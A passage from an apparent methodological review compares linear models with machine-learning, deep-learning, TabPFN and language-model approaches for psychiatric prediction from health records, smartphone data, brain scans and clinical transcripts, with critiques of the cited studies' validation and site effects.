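Variance should no longer limit flexible models in very large datasets. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) used 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million patients in seven American health systems. Its baseline was an existing logistic regression with about 100 predictors. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* describes how Simon and colleagues built such a model from nearly 20 million visits, using the lasso to select from predictors such as diagnoses, medications and past suicide attempts.

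Shortreed and colleagues expanded the list to about 1,500 predictors describing the timing and frequency of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits over five years. They trained a lasso logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, then averaged the three models' predictions. The table shows results for outcomes within 90 days of visits to mental-health specialists. The last two columns give the share of attempts and deaths that followed the roughly 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk.

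| Model | AUC, attempts | AUC, deaths | Attempts found | Deaths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, about 100 predictors | 0.848 | 0.823 | 16.0% | 15.3% |
| Logistic regression, about 1,500 | 0.850 | 0.815 | 18.1% | 12.4% |
| Random forest, about 1,500 | 0.846 | 0.794 | 17.2% | 11.6% |
| Neural network, about 1,500 | 0.853 | 0.821 | 17.2% | 9.2% |
| Average of the three larger models | 0.858 | 0.837 | 18.2% | 13.6% |

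Averaging the larger models raised the AUC by 0.010 for attempts and 0.014 for deaths. The averaged model also found more of the attempts, partly because it flagged more visits (about 49,000, compared with 46,000 for the simple model). The simple model found the largest share of deaths, though its interval overlapped with the averaged model's. The simple model may have had a small unfair advantage, since some test visits could have been used to develop it.

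Deaths followed only about 0.023% of visits, or roughly 3,200 of 14 million. That is a small number of cases for a model with 1,500 predictors, which may be why the random forest did worst on deaths. Attempts followed about 98,000 visits, so a lack of cases cannot easily explain why flexible models gained so little in predicting attempts. More likely, a weighted sum of well-chosen predictors already captures most of the usable information in these records.

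Shortreed and colleagues think the expert-designed predictors were probably a key reason for the strong results. But all the models relied on the experts' work, so the study does not measure how much it contributed. They also cite a similar result from Sweden, where Chen and colleagues compared an ensemble using 425 predictors (AUC 0.875) with a logistic regression using 100 (AUC 0.872).

A simple model is also easier for a health system to run. Programming 100 predictors takes less work than programming 1,500, and frequently updating a complex model for a whole population could slow the records system that clinicians use.

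### What reviews and external tests add

The suicide result agrees with a broader review of clinical prediction. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*, examined 71 studies across medicine, published between January 2016 and August 2017. The median study had 1,250 people and 19 predictors. The reviewers counted ridge, lasso and elastic net as logistic regression, and trees, forests, neural networks and support vector machines as machine learning.

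They checked each comparison for five problems, including faulty validation and giving different predictors to the two kinds of model. To average the results, they converted each AUC to a logit, log(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which removes the upper limit of 1. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in logit AUC between the two kinds of model was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.18. In the other 137, the average was 0.34 higher for machine learning (0.20 to 0.47).

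If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, a lead of 0.34 would mean an AUC of about 0.81 for machine learning. In the sounder comparisons, the interval for machine learning's AUC would run from 0.71 to 0.78. Machine learning could therefore have a modest advantage that the review could not detect, but the larger advantage appeared only where the comparison was unclear or unfair.

The review excluded high-dimensional data and predictions for individual images or signals, and 22 of its 26 neural-network studies used one hidden layer. The review's conclusion therefore applies to tables of clinical measurements and the methods of the time, and gives little information about deep networks.

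External validation is a better test of whether simple models still work on new data. *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* used an elastic net to predict the severity of depression from five measures, including general functioning, neuroticism and childhood emotional abuse. The data covered 3,021 people with mood disorders from ten European research and clinical settings. In nine external samples, the correlation between predicted and actual severity averaged 0.60, which corresponds to 36% of the variance. A small linear model can therefore transfer between clinics, but there was no flexible model for comparison, so it is unclear whether linearity was the reason.

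*A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026) compared seven algorithms for predicting suicide attempts in young people with depression. Deep learning and random forests lost accuracy in external validation, while a combination of a support vector machine and an elastic net remained accurate, with an AUC of 0.84. But the researchers kept only models with an AUC above 0.8 in both training and testing, so the test results influenced which model was chosen. There were also so few attempts that the results were very imprecise. The high-risk group had 5.5 times the attempt rate of the others, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 22.

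### Forecasting from smartphone data

Phones can supply many measurements per person, which might suit deep networks better. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used data from the College Experience Study, which followed 215 students at Dartmouth College between 2017 and 2022. The data included sleep, movement, location and phone use. The task was to forecast, one week ahead, a student's score on the PHQ-4, a four-question measure of anxiety and depression. Scores were divided into normal, mild, moderate and severe.

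The 24,778 samples came from only 215 people. For each student, the researchers trained the models on the earliest 70% of samples, tuned them on the next 10% and tested them on the last 20%, so every student appeared in both the training and test data. The best versions also received the student's identity, which let them learn which students usually had severe symptoms.

Feng and colleagues report each model's macro-F1 with the identity and how much the identity added. Subtracting the second from the first gives the right-hand column:

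| Model | Macro-F1 with identity | Macro-F1 without identity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Simple neural network | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Support vector machine | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Random forest | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The transformer, a deep network that learns which parts of a sequence to weigh most, scored 0.08 higher than logistic regression when both were given the student's identity. Without the identity, boosted trees scored highest, but all the models scored poorly. Labelling every sample normal would have scored 0.18. The scores without the identity (right-hand column) may be slightly too low, because the researchers chose each model's settings with the identity included.

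Without the student's identity, logistic regression found 24% of severe samples and the transformer 12%, but more than 95% of both models' "severe" predictions were wrong. Neither would be useful for a student who had just installed the app. The deep models did better for students with a long record, which fits the case for personalised models that share information across people. The comparison lacks an important baseline, a rule that repeats each student's most recent score.

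The transformer's lead also depended on its loss function. The researchers tried two that give extra weight to rare or difficult cases, but only on the neural networks. With an ordinary loss function, the transformer's macro-F1 was 0.50, the same as logistic regression's. The simple neural network still reached 0.54.

Hand-crafted features helped even the deep models. An earlier project had reduced 172 measurements to 35 features, and Feng and colleagues also grouped these into five categories, such as sleep and social time. The five categories worked better than the 35 features for most of the traditional models and for the simple neural network. The transformer did worst with all 35 features recorded daily, whereas the convolutional network did best with them.

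The language models, GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3, read the measurements as text. They scored about 0.44 when given labelled examples, whatever their size. This result may not hold for the much stronger language models that now exist.

### TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables

Most neural networks start with random weights and have to learn everything from the study's own data. The Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network (TabPFN) is a transformer that its developers have already trained on millions of artificial tables. The pretraining works roughly as follows:

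1. A program invents a random rule linking some features to an outcome, then generates a table of imaginary cases that follow the rule.
2. The network receives the table with some outcomes hidden and predicts them from the remaining rows. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors.
3. The program repeats this with new rules and new tables, so the network learns a general method for predicting from a table.

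A researcher with data on 150 patients gives the trained network all 150 rows with their diagnoses, plus a new patient's row without one. The network compares values across rows and columns and returns a probability for the new patient's diagnosis in a single pass. It uses the 150 patients as reference examples without training on them, so its weights do not change.

*TabPFN* (2025), a paper written for statisticians, explains this as approximate Bayesian inference. If *D* is the table of patients, *x* the new patient's features and *r* a possible rule, the network approximates:

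P(outcome | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(outcome | *x*, *r*) × P(*r* | *D*)

The sum runs over all the rules that the program could have generated, and a rule's prediction counts for more if the rule is common in the artificial tables and fits the 150 patients well. Ridge regression has a similar interpretation, except that it covers only weighted sums and favours small weights. TabPFN also includes curves and interactions, but its pretraining makes some rules more plausible than others before any patient data are used. This can keep variance low without requiring a linear model. In the same paper, TabPFN sometimes predicted better than the lasso even when the lasso's assumptions were correct.

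The first version of TabPFN accepted 1,000 rows and 100 features. The current one, which the company Prior Labs released in September 2026, accepts a million rows and 6,000 features. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place on seven general benchmarks. Tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still did better on large datasets and on tests with data from later periods or new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives in the latter tests.

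Independent clinical results are less favourable to TabPFN, although they concern earlier versions. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve standard models on twelve tasks, mostly about cancer and none psychiatric. TabPFN-2.5 beat the best standard model on two tasks and lost on ten, but most differences in AUC were no larger than 0.02. Comparing one model with the best of twelve also favours the standard models. TabPFN-2.5 typically took 5.5 times as long to run as the best standard model.

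The datasets had 788 to 139,528 patients, and most were much larger than a typical psychiatric study. Shaktah and colleagues also summarise 21 earlier clinical comparisons. Seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured standard models and seven gave mixed results. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than boosted trees on datasets about diabetes and heart disease, but the differences were smaller than the margins of error. It scored lower than boosted trees on two sets of hospital records (0.79 compared with 0.82, and 0.76 compared with 0.79).

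Researchers have only begun to apply TabPFN to psychiatric data. *Differentiation between psychotic and non-psychotic major depression* (2026) applied it to medical records to tell the two forms of depression apart. *Machine Learning-Based Multidimensional Health Decline Prediction Framework* (2026) compared it with the best of 14 other algorithms for predicting depression and four other health problems in middle-aged and older people. The 14 included ridge, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, but the best of them for each problem was an ensemble of trees. *Harnessing small-data machine learning* proposes TabPFN for forecasting an individual patient's mental health but does not test it.

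*Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, a study in a neighbouring field, makes a more direct comparison with a linear model. It gave three models the same ten predictors and kept each patient's data within a single fold. The average AUC was 0.82 for TabPFN, 0.79 for a random forest and 0.73 for logistic regression. The standard deviations ranged from 0.05 to 0.10 and the sample was small, so the models could rank differently in a new group of patients.

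TabPFN replaces the linear predictor, but someone still has to decide what goes into the input table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), which introduced the second version, advises users to keep using their own knowledge to design features and clean data.

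## Linear and deep models on brain scans

A login count or questionnaire score is already a summary, so a deep network has few further features to learn from it. A brain scan contains millions of measurements arranged in space, much like the photographs on which deep networks first outperformed other methods. Scans are therefore a better test of whether learned features can beat expert-designed ones.

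The largest comparisons use the UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers that aimed to scan 100,000 of them. Most of the volunteers are healthy, so researchers have mainly compared how well models predict age and sex. These labels contain almost no errors, unlike psychiatric diagnoses.

### Ten groups by age and sex

Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, asked whether brain scans contain nonlinear patterns that models can use at current sample sizes. They sorted 9,300 people into ten groups by age and sex and trained models to assign each person to a group from their brain scans. They used ten groups so that the task would resemble two standard image-recognition tests, one with ten handwritten digits and the other with ten types of clothing. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

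The study compared three linear models, three support vector machines with nonlinear kernels and several deep networks, using 100 to 8,000 training cases. Kernel models overtook linear ones at about 1,000 images of digits and 4,000 of clothing. With 8,000 images, even the worst kernel model scored 4 points higher than the best linear one on digits and 2 points higher on clothing, and a convolutional network scored about 3 points higher still.

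Linear, kernel and deep models performed about equally on brain scans. With 164 regional measures from structural scans and 8,000 people, the best kernel model reached 37.6% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for logistic regression and 38.3% for linear discriminant analysis. Convolutional networks trained on single slices through the middle of the brain reached 34.7% to 36.5%, depending on the direction of the slice, compared with 36.1% to 37.6% for logistic regression. The models also performed about equally on functional connectivity and in predicting fluid intelligence, household income or household size. Accuracy on the ten groups was still rising at 8,000 people, even for the linear models.

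One possible reason is that convolution suits photographs better than brain scans. Convolution applies the same pattern detector at every position, which helps when a cat can appear anywhere in a picture. Researchers align brain scans to a common template, so the hippocampus is always in roughly the same place, and a linear model can give that place its own weight.

Noise is another possible reason. Schulz and colleagues reduced the digit images to eight principal components and added increasing amounts of random noise. The kernel models' lead shrank, and at the highest noise level the learning curves resembled those for brain scans, with all the models performing similarly and still improving as the sample grew. Noise can blur a curved boundary between two groups until the best boundary is almost straight. Brain scans may therefore contain nonlinear patterns that models cannot use without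 data from far more people. Schulz and colleagues could not tell whether noise was hiding such patterns or whether the patterns were rare.

The 2019 preprint *Deep learning for brains?* described kernel and deep methods as largely unable to access nonlinear patterns at every scale examined. The published version limited this claim to the methods tested. It also added a three-dimensional network trained on whole-brain scans from 8,000 people, which identified sex with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a penalised logistic regression on 1,024 principal components. For age, the network and a penalised linear regression both had an *R*² of 0.61.

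### A reply using whole-brain scans

In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) objected that most of these tests had not let networks use their main advantage, which is learning features from the data. A network given prepared features or a single slice has little chance to learn better ones.

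They trained convolutional networks on whole-brain maps of grey matter from 12,314 UK Biobank participants with no known mental illness. Each map had about 2.1 million values. The standard models received only 784 numbers calculated from the same map. The table compares the network with the best standard model on each task:

| Task | People in training | Best standard model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
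| Ten age and sex groups | 10,000 | 51.2% correct (support vector machine, sigmoid kernel) | 58.2% correct |
| Sex | 10,000 | 97.45% correct (linear discriminant analysis) | 98.34% correct |
| Age | 10,000 | Average error 3.25 years (kernel ridge regression) | Average error 2.94 years |
| Cognitive test score | 428 | Average error 1.81 points | Average error 1.74 points |

The seven-point lead on the ten groups is over a nonlinear model, so it does not directly measure how much worse a linear predictor performs. The cognitive test was the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point screening test for dementia, and the scans came from a separate study of 828 older people, some with Alzheimer's disease. The test score was the only clinical outcome of the four, and the network's advantage on it was just 0.07 points.

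Abrol and colleagues found all four differences statistically significant. But their tests treated repeated random splits of the same people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. On the ten groups, the networks' lead was significant only with 2,000 or more people in the training set. With 100, the networks did about as well as the standard models.

Abrol and colleagues also found a coding error in the earlier study's test of the three-dimensional network. The usual formula for *R*² is:

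*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is a person's actual age, *ŷ* the predicted age and *ȳ* the average actual age. The code had swapped the actual and predicted ages. This leaves the top of the fraction unchanged, but the bottom then measures the spread of the predicted ages. Predictions usually vary less than actual ages, so the swap makes *R*² too low.

The size of the error depends on how much the predictions vary. The variance of well-calibrated predictions is *R*² times the variance of the actual ages, so the swapped formula gives 1 − (1 − *R*²)/*R*². A reported value of 0.61 would correspond to a true *R*² of about 0.72, well above the linear model's 0.61. When Abrol and colleagues corrected the code and ran it on their own data, the network's *R*² rose and the network clearly beat the standard models.

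The error affects only this figure. Accuracy and average error in years do not depend on the order in which the ages are entered, so the sex result and the comparisons of linear models, kernel models and networks on slices or prepared features still stand. The archived text of the 2020 article still gives 0.61 for the network. Schulz later included the study in a doctoral thesis that again describes linear models as rivalling deep learning on age and sex.

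The best standard model in the reply reached 51% on the ten age and sex groups, compared with 38% for the regional measures in the original study. Part of this gap comes from using whole-brain maps instead of regional measures, but Abrol and colleagues say their standard models did considerably better at the same training sizes. They suggest several causes, including differences in how the two teams smoothed and masked the scans, a larger validation set, and a limit of 10,000 steps for fitting each model instead of 100 or 1,000. They did not test which of these mattered. The 13-point gap between the two teams' standard models is almost twice the networks' seven-point lead, so how the data are prepared may matter more than the type of model.

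### A small network trained on 100 scans

Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, show that a deep network can be a reasonable alternative to a linear model even without thousands of scans. Their convolutional network has 3 million weights, compared with 46 million for a three-dimensional version of ResNet-50, a popular image network. During training they used dropout, shifted each scan by up to two voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), and mirrored it with 50% probability. The shifts and reflections give the network more varied examples without requiring scans from more people.

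The table shows how accurately three models identified the sex of about 1,000 people in a test set. The elastic net, a penalised linear model, used regional measures, and the two neural networks used whole scans.

| People in training | Elastic net | ResNet-50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0% | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,036 | 86.2% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| 4,662 | 87.8% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| 9,841 | 88.4% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

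With 100 people in the training set, the small network was already 7.7 points ahead of the linear model. It also predicted age better than an elastic net at every training size from 50 to 12,949 people.

Regularisation explains much of the network's success. With 2,072 people in training and none of the three measures against overfitting, its average error was 0.3 years on the training data but 3.67 years on new people. With all three, the error on new people fell to 2.82 years. Peng and colleagues found that doubling the sample reduced the error by 0.3 to 0.4 years, so the three measures helped roughly as much as a four- to sevenfold increase in sample size. Adding one more layer to the regularised network raised the error to 3.59 years, reversing most of this improvement.

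Although the network was trained on 100 people, the result depended on data from more. Peng and colleagues had developed the network and its training settings mainly on the age task, using a separate validation set of 518 people. Similarly, Abrol and colleagues tuned their models on 1,157 people, even when they trained them on 100. A clinic with 100 patients would have to choose its settings using those same patients. Peng and colleagues' margins of error also don't account for how much the result would change if the network were trained on a different 100 people.

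Sex is also unusually easy to predict from a brain scan. A small network can learn a strong pattern from 100 accurately labelled people, but it may not be able to learn a weak one from 100 people with uncertain diagnoses.

### Inputs and predictors compared separately

Peng and colleagues' table changes two things at once, because the linear model had hand-crafted inputs and the networks did not. Comparing linear models across the three studies helps to separate the two. With 8,000 to 10,000 people in training, their accuracy for sex was:

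| Study | Input to the linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Regional measures | 88.4% |
| Abrol and colleagues | 784 random projections of the whole grey-matter map | 97.45% |
| Schulz and colleagues | 1,024 principal components of the whole scan | 98.0% |

A random projection is a weighted sum of all the voxels in a scan, with the weights drawn at random. A few hundred of them roughly preserve how similar people's scans are to one another, and no expert has to choose which regions matter. A linear model on these projections came within one point of the network's accuracy, while a linear model on regional measures was about ten points behind. When predicting sex, hand-crafted inputs seem to have reduced accuracy far more than a linear predictor did.

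Head size could explain part of the difference. Peng and colleagues scaled the scans for their networks so that all heads were the same size. Abrol and colleagues used a processing step called modulation, which preserves information about each person's original tissue volumes. Men have larger heads on average, so Abrol and colleagues' linear model may have identified some people's sex from size alone.

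For predicting age, the choice of model seems to matter more than how the scans are summarised. Peng and colleagues gave their elastic net up to 5,000 principal components of whole scans, and their neural network still predicted age better. The ten-group task is less clear, because Abrol and colleagues did not test a penalised linear model on all 2.1 million voxels. The standard models scored seven points lower, perhaps partly because each scan was reduced to 784 numbers. Ridge regression could have used every voxel, since with 10,000 people it would have at most 10,000 effective parameters.

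Abrol and colleagues also gave the standard models embeddings from their trained network. All of these models, including the linear ones, then did about as well as the network itself. This is to be expected, because the last layer of such a network is a set of weighted sums. It means that a linear predictor loses little performance once the features are good enough.

But the network had learned those features from up to 10,000 scans labeled with age and sex. Researchers with 150 patients could not learn equally good features from their own data and would need embeddings from a network trained elsewhere.

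### Depression at unseen clinics

The results for age and sex don't carry over to depression. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025) used scans from 2,772 people with depression and 4,240 healthy controls at 31 sites. The scans came from ENIGMA, a consortium that pools data from research groups around the world.

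The researchers measured the thickness, curvature and depth of the brain's folded surface at about 75,000 points, which gives far more detail than regional averages. They then flattened each hemisphere into images of 224 × 224 pixels. One model was DenseNet, a deep convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The other was a linear support vector machine that used each pixel as a separate feature.

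When the researchers tested the models on scans from sites left out of training, DenseNet had a balanced accuracy of 51% and the support vector machine 53%. The difference is within the variation between test groups, and both results are close to chance. Combining thickness, curvature and depth worked no better than using any one of them.

When every site contributed people to both training and testing, DenseNet rose to 58% and the support vector machine to 55%. A reader might conclude from these figures alone that deep learning had found a weak but real sign of depression.

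### How a scanner can reveal a diagnosis

Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, had already found a larger gap of this kind in an overlapping ENIGMA sample. They used 152 regional measures from 2,288 patients and 3,077 controls in 30 cohorts. Their eight methods included ridge, lasso, random forests and several support vector machines.

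Sites differ in their scanners and settings, and these differences affect the measurements. Belov and colleagues found that a support vector machine could identify the site from the brain measures much better than it could identify depression. Sites also differ in their share of patients. Patients made up 25% of the largest cohort but 61% of another large one, and four cohorts contained no controls at all. A model that can identify the scanner can therefore predict the diagnosis fairly well.

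Based on the cohort sizes, guessing the diagnosis from the site alone, without using the scans, would give a balanced accuracy of 67%. The rule would call everyone depressed at sites where patients exceed their overall share of 43%, and call everyone at the other sites a control. It would correctly classify 66% of the patients and 68% of the controls. The best of the eight methods reached a balanced accuracy of 64%.

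When Belov and colleagues made the numbers of patients and controls equal at every site, balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues did the same with their surface maps, and the performance of both models fell close to chance.

Both groups also tried to remove site differences with a method called ComBat. In simplified form, it adjusts each measurement *x* from site *s* as follows:

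adjusted *x* = *m* + (*x* − *m* − *a*ₛ) / *b*ₛ

Here *m* is the value expected for a person of that age and sex, *a*ₛ is the site's average departure from expected values, and *b*ₛ is how widely its measurements vary relative to other sites. If one scanner makes the cortex look 0.1 mm too thick, ComBat subtracts 0.1 mm from its measurements. The table shows balanced accuracy for three of Belov and colleagues' methods and both of Goya-Maldonado and colleagues' models:

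| Study and model | Sites mixed | Sites mixed, ComBat | Unseen sites | Unseen sites, ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belov and colleagues, linear support vector machine | 61.6% | 52.4% | 51.2% | 51.9% |
| Belov and colleagues, curved-kernel support vector machine | 63.9% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Belov and colleagues, random forest | 61.3% | 50.7% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, linear support vector machine | 55.1% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
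| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, DenseNet | 57.8% | 56.1% | 51.2% | 50.8% |

When sites were mixed, ComBat removed most of the apparent accuracy for every model except DenseNet. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues suggest that ComBat left nonlinear differences between sites, which the network could still use. After ComBat, DenseNet scored eight points higher than the linear model with sites mixed but no higher at unseen sites, so its extra flexibility probably helped it recognise scanners rather than depression.

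ComBat can also remove real effects of illness. If a site recruits mostly patients and depression thins the cortex slightly, part of that site's difference from the average is due to depression, and ComBat subtracts it along with the scanner's effect. This cannot fully explain the poor results, because the models also did badly at unseen sites without ComBat. In Belov and colleagues' larger cohorts, models trained and tested within a single site reached only 50% to 55%.

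Site effects can also make a subgroup look unusually easy to identify. When Belov and colleagues limited the patients to those taking antidepressants, balanced accuracy was 72% with sites mixed but fell to 53% with ComBat. They note that earlier large studies of depression had not dealt with site effects, which may be one reason Flint and colleagues reported 61%.

### Possible reasons for the failure on depression

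A poor choice of model is unlikely to explain the depression results. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues trained the same two kinds of model to identify the sex of healthy people from the same kind of surface maps, separately at three of their largest sites. Each site had 397 to 723 people, and DenseNet consistently beat the linear model. So a network can learn useful nonlinear patterns from these maps with only a few hundred people. A different network might still do better on depression, especially if it also used the deeper brain regions that surface maps leave out.

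*Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (2026) found that linear models on preselected anatomical features were also highly competitive with deep networks in other diagnostic tasks, across many public collections of structural scans. It recommends using a deep network to measure these expert-defined features quickly and a linear model to make the prediction from them.

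Wrong labels lower measured accuracy, but probably not enough to explain results this close to chance. If a fraction *e* of patients and controls have the wrong label, and the errors are unrelated to their scans, then in a balanced test set:

measured accuracy = 50% + (true accuracy − 50%) × (1 − 2*e*)

With 20% of the labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 68%, and a score of 52% would imply a true accuracy of only about 53%. This calculation leaves out the additional harm that wrong labels do during training. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* examined this for traits measured on a scale. In one analysis, the researchers trained ridge regression on 250 to 4,450 UK Biobank participants and tested it on the same 500 people each time. The paper found that the unreliability of many commonly used measures can markedly limit prediction.

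Another possible reason is the variation among patients that Schnack and Kahn emphasised. Belov and colleagues tried dividing patients by sex, age at first episode, number of episodes and antidepressant use, but no group was much easier to identify after they accounted for site effects. There may still be subtypes that these divisions miss.

The simplest explanation is that structural scans contain very little information about who has depression. By the formula Schnack and Kahn used, an accuracy of 52% corresponds to an effect size *d* of only about 0.10, so the model's outputs for patients and controls overlap almost completely. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022) found that the links between brain scans and people's scores were weaker for structural scans than for functional ones, and weaker for mental-health questionnaires than for cognitive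 tests. The ENIGMA studies used structural scans to predict a psychiatric diagnosis, so they may have combined a less informative type of scan with an outcome that is hard to predict.

Accuracy may be higher with functional scans. Qin and colleagues, cited by Belov and colleagues, reported 81.5% accuracy for depression using functional scans from several sites. But Goya-Maldonado and colleagues list that study among those whose way of splitting the data could inflate accuracy, so the figure needs confirmation at unseen sites.

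More data would help if there is a weak signal to find, but researchers disagree about how much. *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* suggests that diagnosis from structural scans may have reached its limit in existing public datasets, which have hundreds to a few thousand scans. Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues (2024), in *Performance reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction*, were more optimistic, estimating that increasing the sample from 1,000 to 1 million people would improve the prediction of cognitive and mental-health measures three- to ninefold. They still described the accuracy expected with 1 million people as "worryingly low".

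## Pretrained models as a substitute for hand-crafted features

Researchers can replace expert-designed features with features from a network that someone else trained on far more data. Like an expert's word list, these features come from outside the study, but they keep more information, such as word order.

### Three ways to reuse a pretrained model

The method that needs the least computation keeps the pretrained model's weights fixed, or "frozen". The model turns each patient's text, recording or scan into an embedding, often of 768 numbers, and a ridge or logistic regression predicts the diagnosis from it. The study's own data must then determine one weight per number, a constant and the strength of the penalty.

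With 150 patients, 768 weights are far too many for least squares. Researchers can rely on the penalty or first compress the embeddings into a few principal components. By the least-squares formula used earlier, 64 components would add 75% of the noise variance to the expected error, while 16 would add 12%. Calculating the components requires no diagnoses, so researchers can calculate them using texts from people outside the study.

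Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on data from the new patients, which can change millions of weights. The weights start from useful values, and training in small steps keeps them close to those values, which regularises the model. Researchers can limit the changes further by tuning only the last few layers or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a table of weights **W** and adds the product **BA** to it, where **B** and **A** are two much smaller trainable tables. If **W** has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, **B** might have 8 columns and **A** 8 rows, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

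In zero-shot prompting, a researcher gives a language model no training examples and estimates no weights. The researcher describes the task, supplies the transcript and asks for a score. Researchers may still need the sample to set the cut-off above which a score counts as depression, and they may also use it to choose the model and the wording of the prompt. Reporting the best of 20 prompts inflates the reported accuracy in the same way as reporting the best of 20 penalty strengths.

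### Early results with text embeddings

*Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP* (Ganesan, Matero and colleagues, 2021) compared the first two methods on samples of 100 and 500 people. The task was to predict people's age and gender from their Facebook posts using RoBERTa, a language model with roughly 110 million weights. Fine-tuning adjusted only the top two layers, which still contain tens of millions of weights.

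| People in training | Task | Fine-tuned | Frozen embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Age (correlation) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 100 | Gender (F1) | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 500 | Age (correlation) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 500 | Gender (F1) | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Ganesan and colleagues found that frozen embeddings did better than fine-tuning every time, even after an extensive search of training settings. But they did not test fine-tuning on a mental-health outcome, and fine-tuning methods have since improved.

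They did include two mental-health tasks when they asked how many components a linear model needs. One was a score for social adjustment at age 11, predicted from children's essays, and the other was the suicide risk of Reddit users. The table shows the smallest number of components that predicted about as well as the best number:

| People in training | Mental health | Age and gender |
|---|---|---|
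| 50 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 22 | 128 |
| 200 | 45 | 512 |
| 500 | 64 | 768 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 768 |

For most of the seven tasks in the study, 64 components, a twelfth of the embedding's size, were enough to perform about as well as the best result. The number needed rises with sample size, as the bias-variance argument predicts. Part of the rise may come from the definition of "about as well", which was within the 95% interval of the best result. That interval is wider in small samples, so a smaller number of components can be enough.

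Unlabelled texts from other people also helped. With labels for 100 children, the correlation for social adjustment was 0.47 when the components came from about 9,000 essays and 0.41 when they came from 500. With labels for 500 children, the difference nearly disappeared.

### Four methods on the same doctor's visits

*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) tests hand-crafted features and all three ways of using a pretrained model on the same people. It uses recordings of 1,108 visits to primary-care clinics in Washington State between 2002 and 2006. In 253 of these visits, the patient scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8. The label is a questionnaire score rather than a diagnosis, but the conversations are from ordinary medical visits in which depression was rarely the main topic.

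Two of the methods used logistic regression, one on LIWC scores and the other on frozen embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a network that represents passages of text as vectors. The researchers also fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer network that can read long documents, and prompted GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 120 billion weights. The table gives the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve. The second measure is higher when the patients a model scores highest are depressed, and guessing would score about 0.23 here.

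| Method | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on LIWC | 0.742 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on frozen embeddings | 0.740 | 0.458 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.664 | 0.394 |
| Prompted GPT-OSS | 0.774 | 0.510 |

The two linear models had almost the same AUC, so replacing expert-designed inputs with learned ones made little difference. The fine-tuned model did worst, even with about 886 visits in each training set, though the paper describes only one configuration for fine-tuning. The prompted model did best without any training on these patients. Its lead over LIWC was 0.03 in AUC (given as 0.01 in the paper's text, which doesn't match its table). With 253 cases, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance could account for the lead.

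LIWC's AUC fell to 0.56 with only the patients' words and 0.53 with only the clinicians' words, while the other two methods lost at most 0.04. Chen and colleagues infer that LIWC needs the combined signal from both speakers, but their averages suggest there may instead be an error. Among people without depression, they report that positive-tone words made up 13.2% of the patients' speech but only 2.9% of the combined transcripts. Patients spoke more than two-fifths of the words, so these figures can hardly both be right.

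Prompting GPT-OSS was not ready for use as a screening test. At the cut-off that gave the best F1, it found 74% of the depressed patients, but 60% of those it flagged were not depressed. The researchers also chose that cut-off using the same visits they tested on.

### Clinical diagnoses and social-media labels

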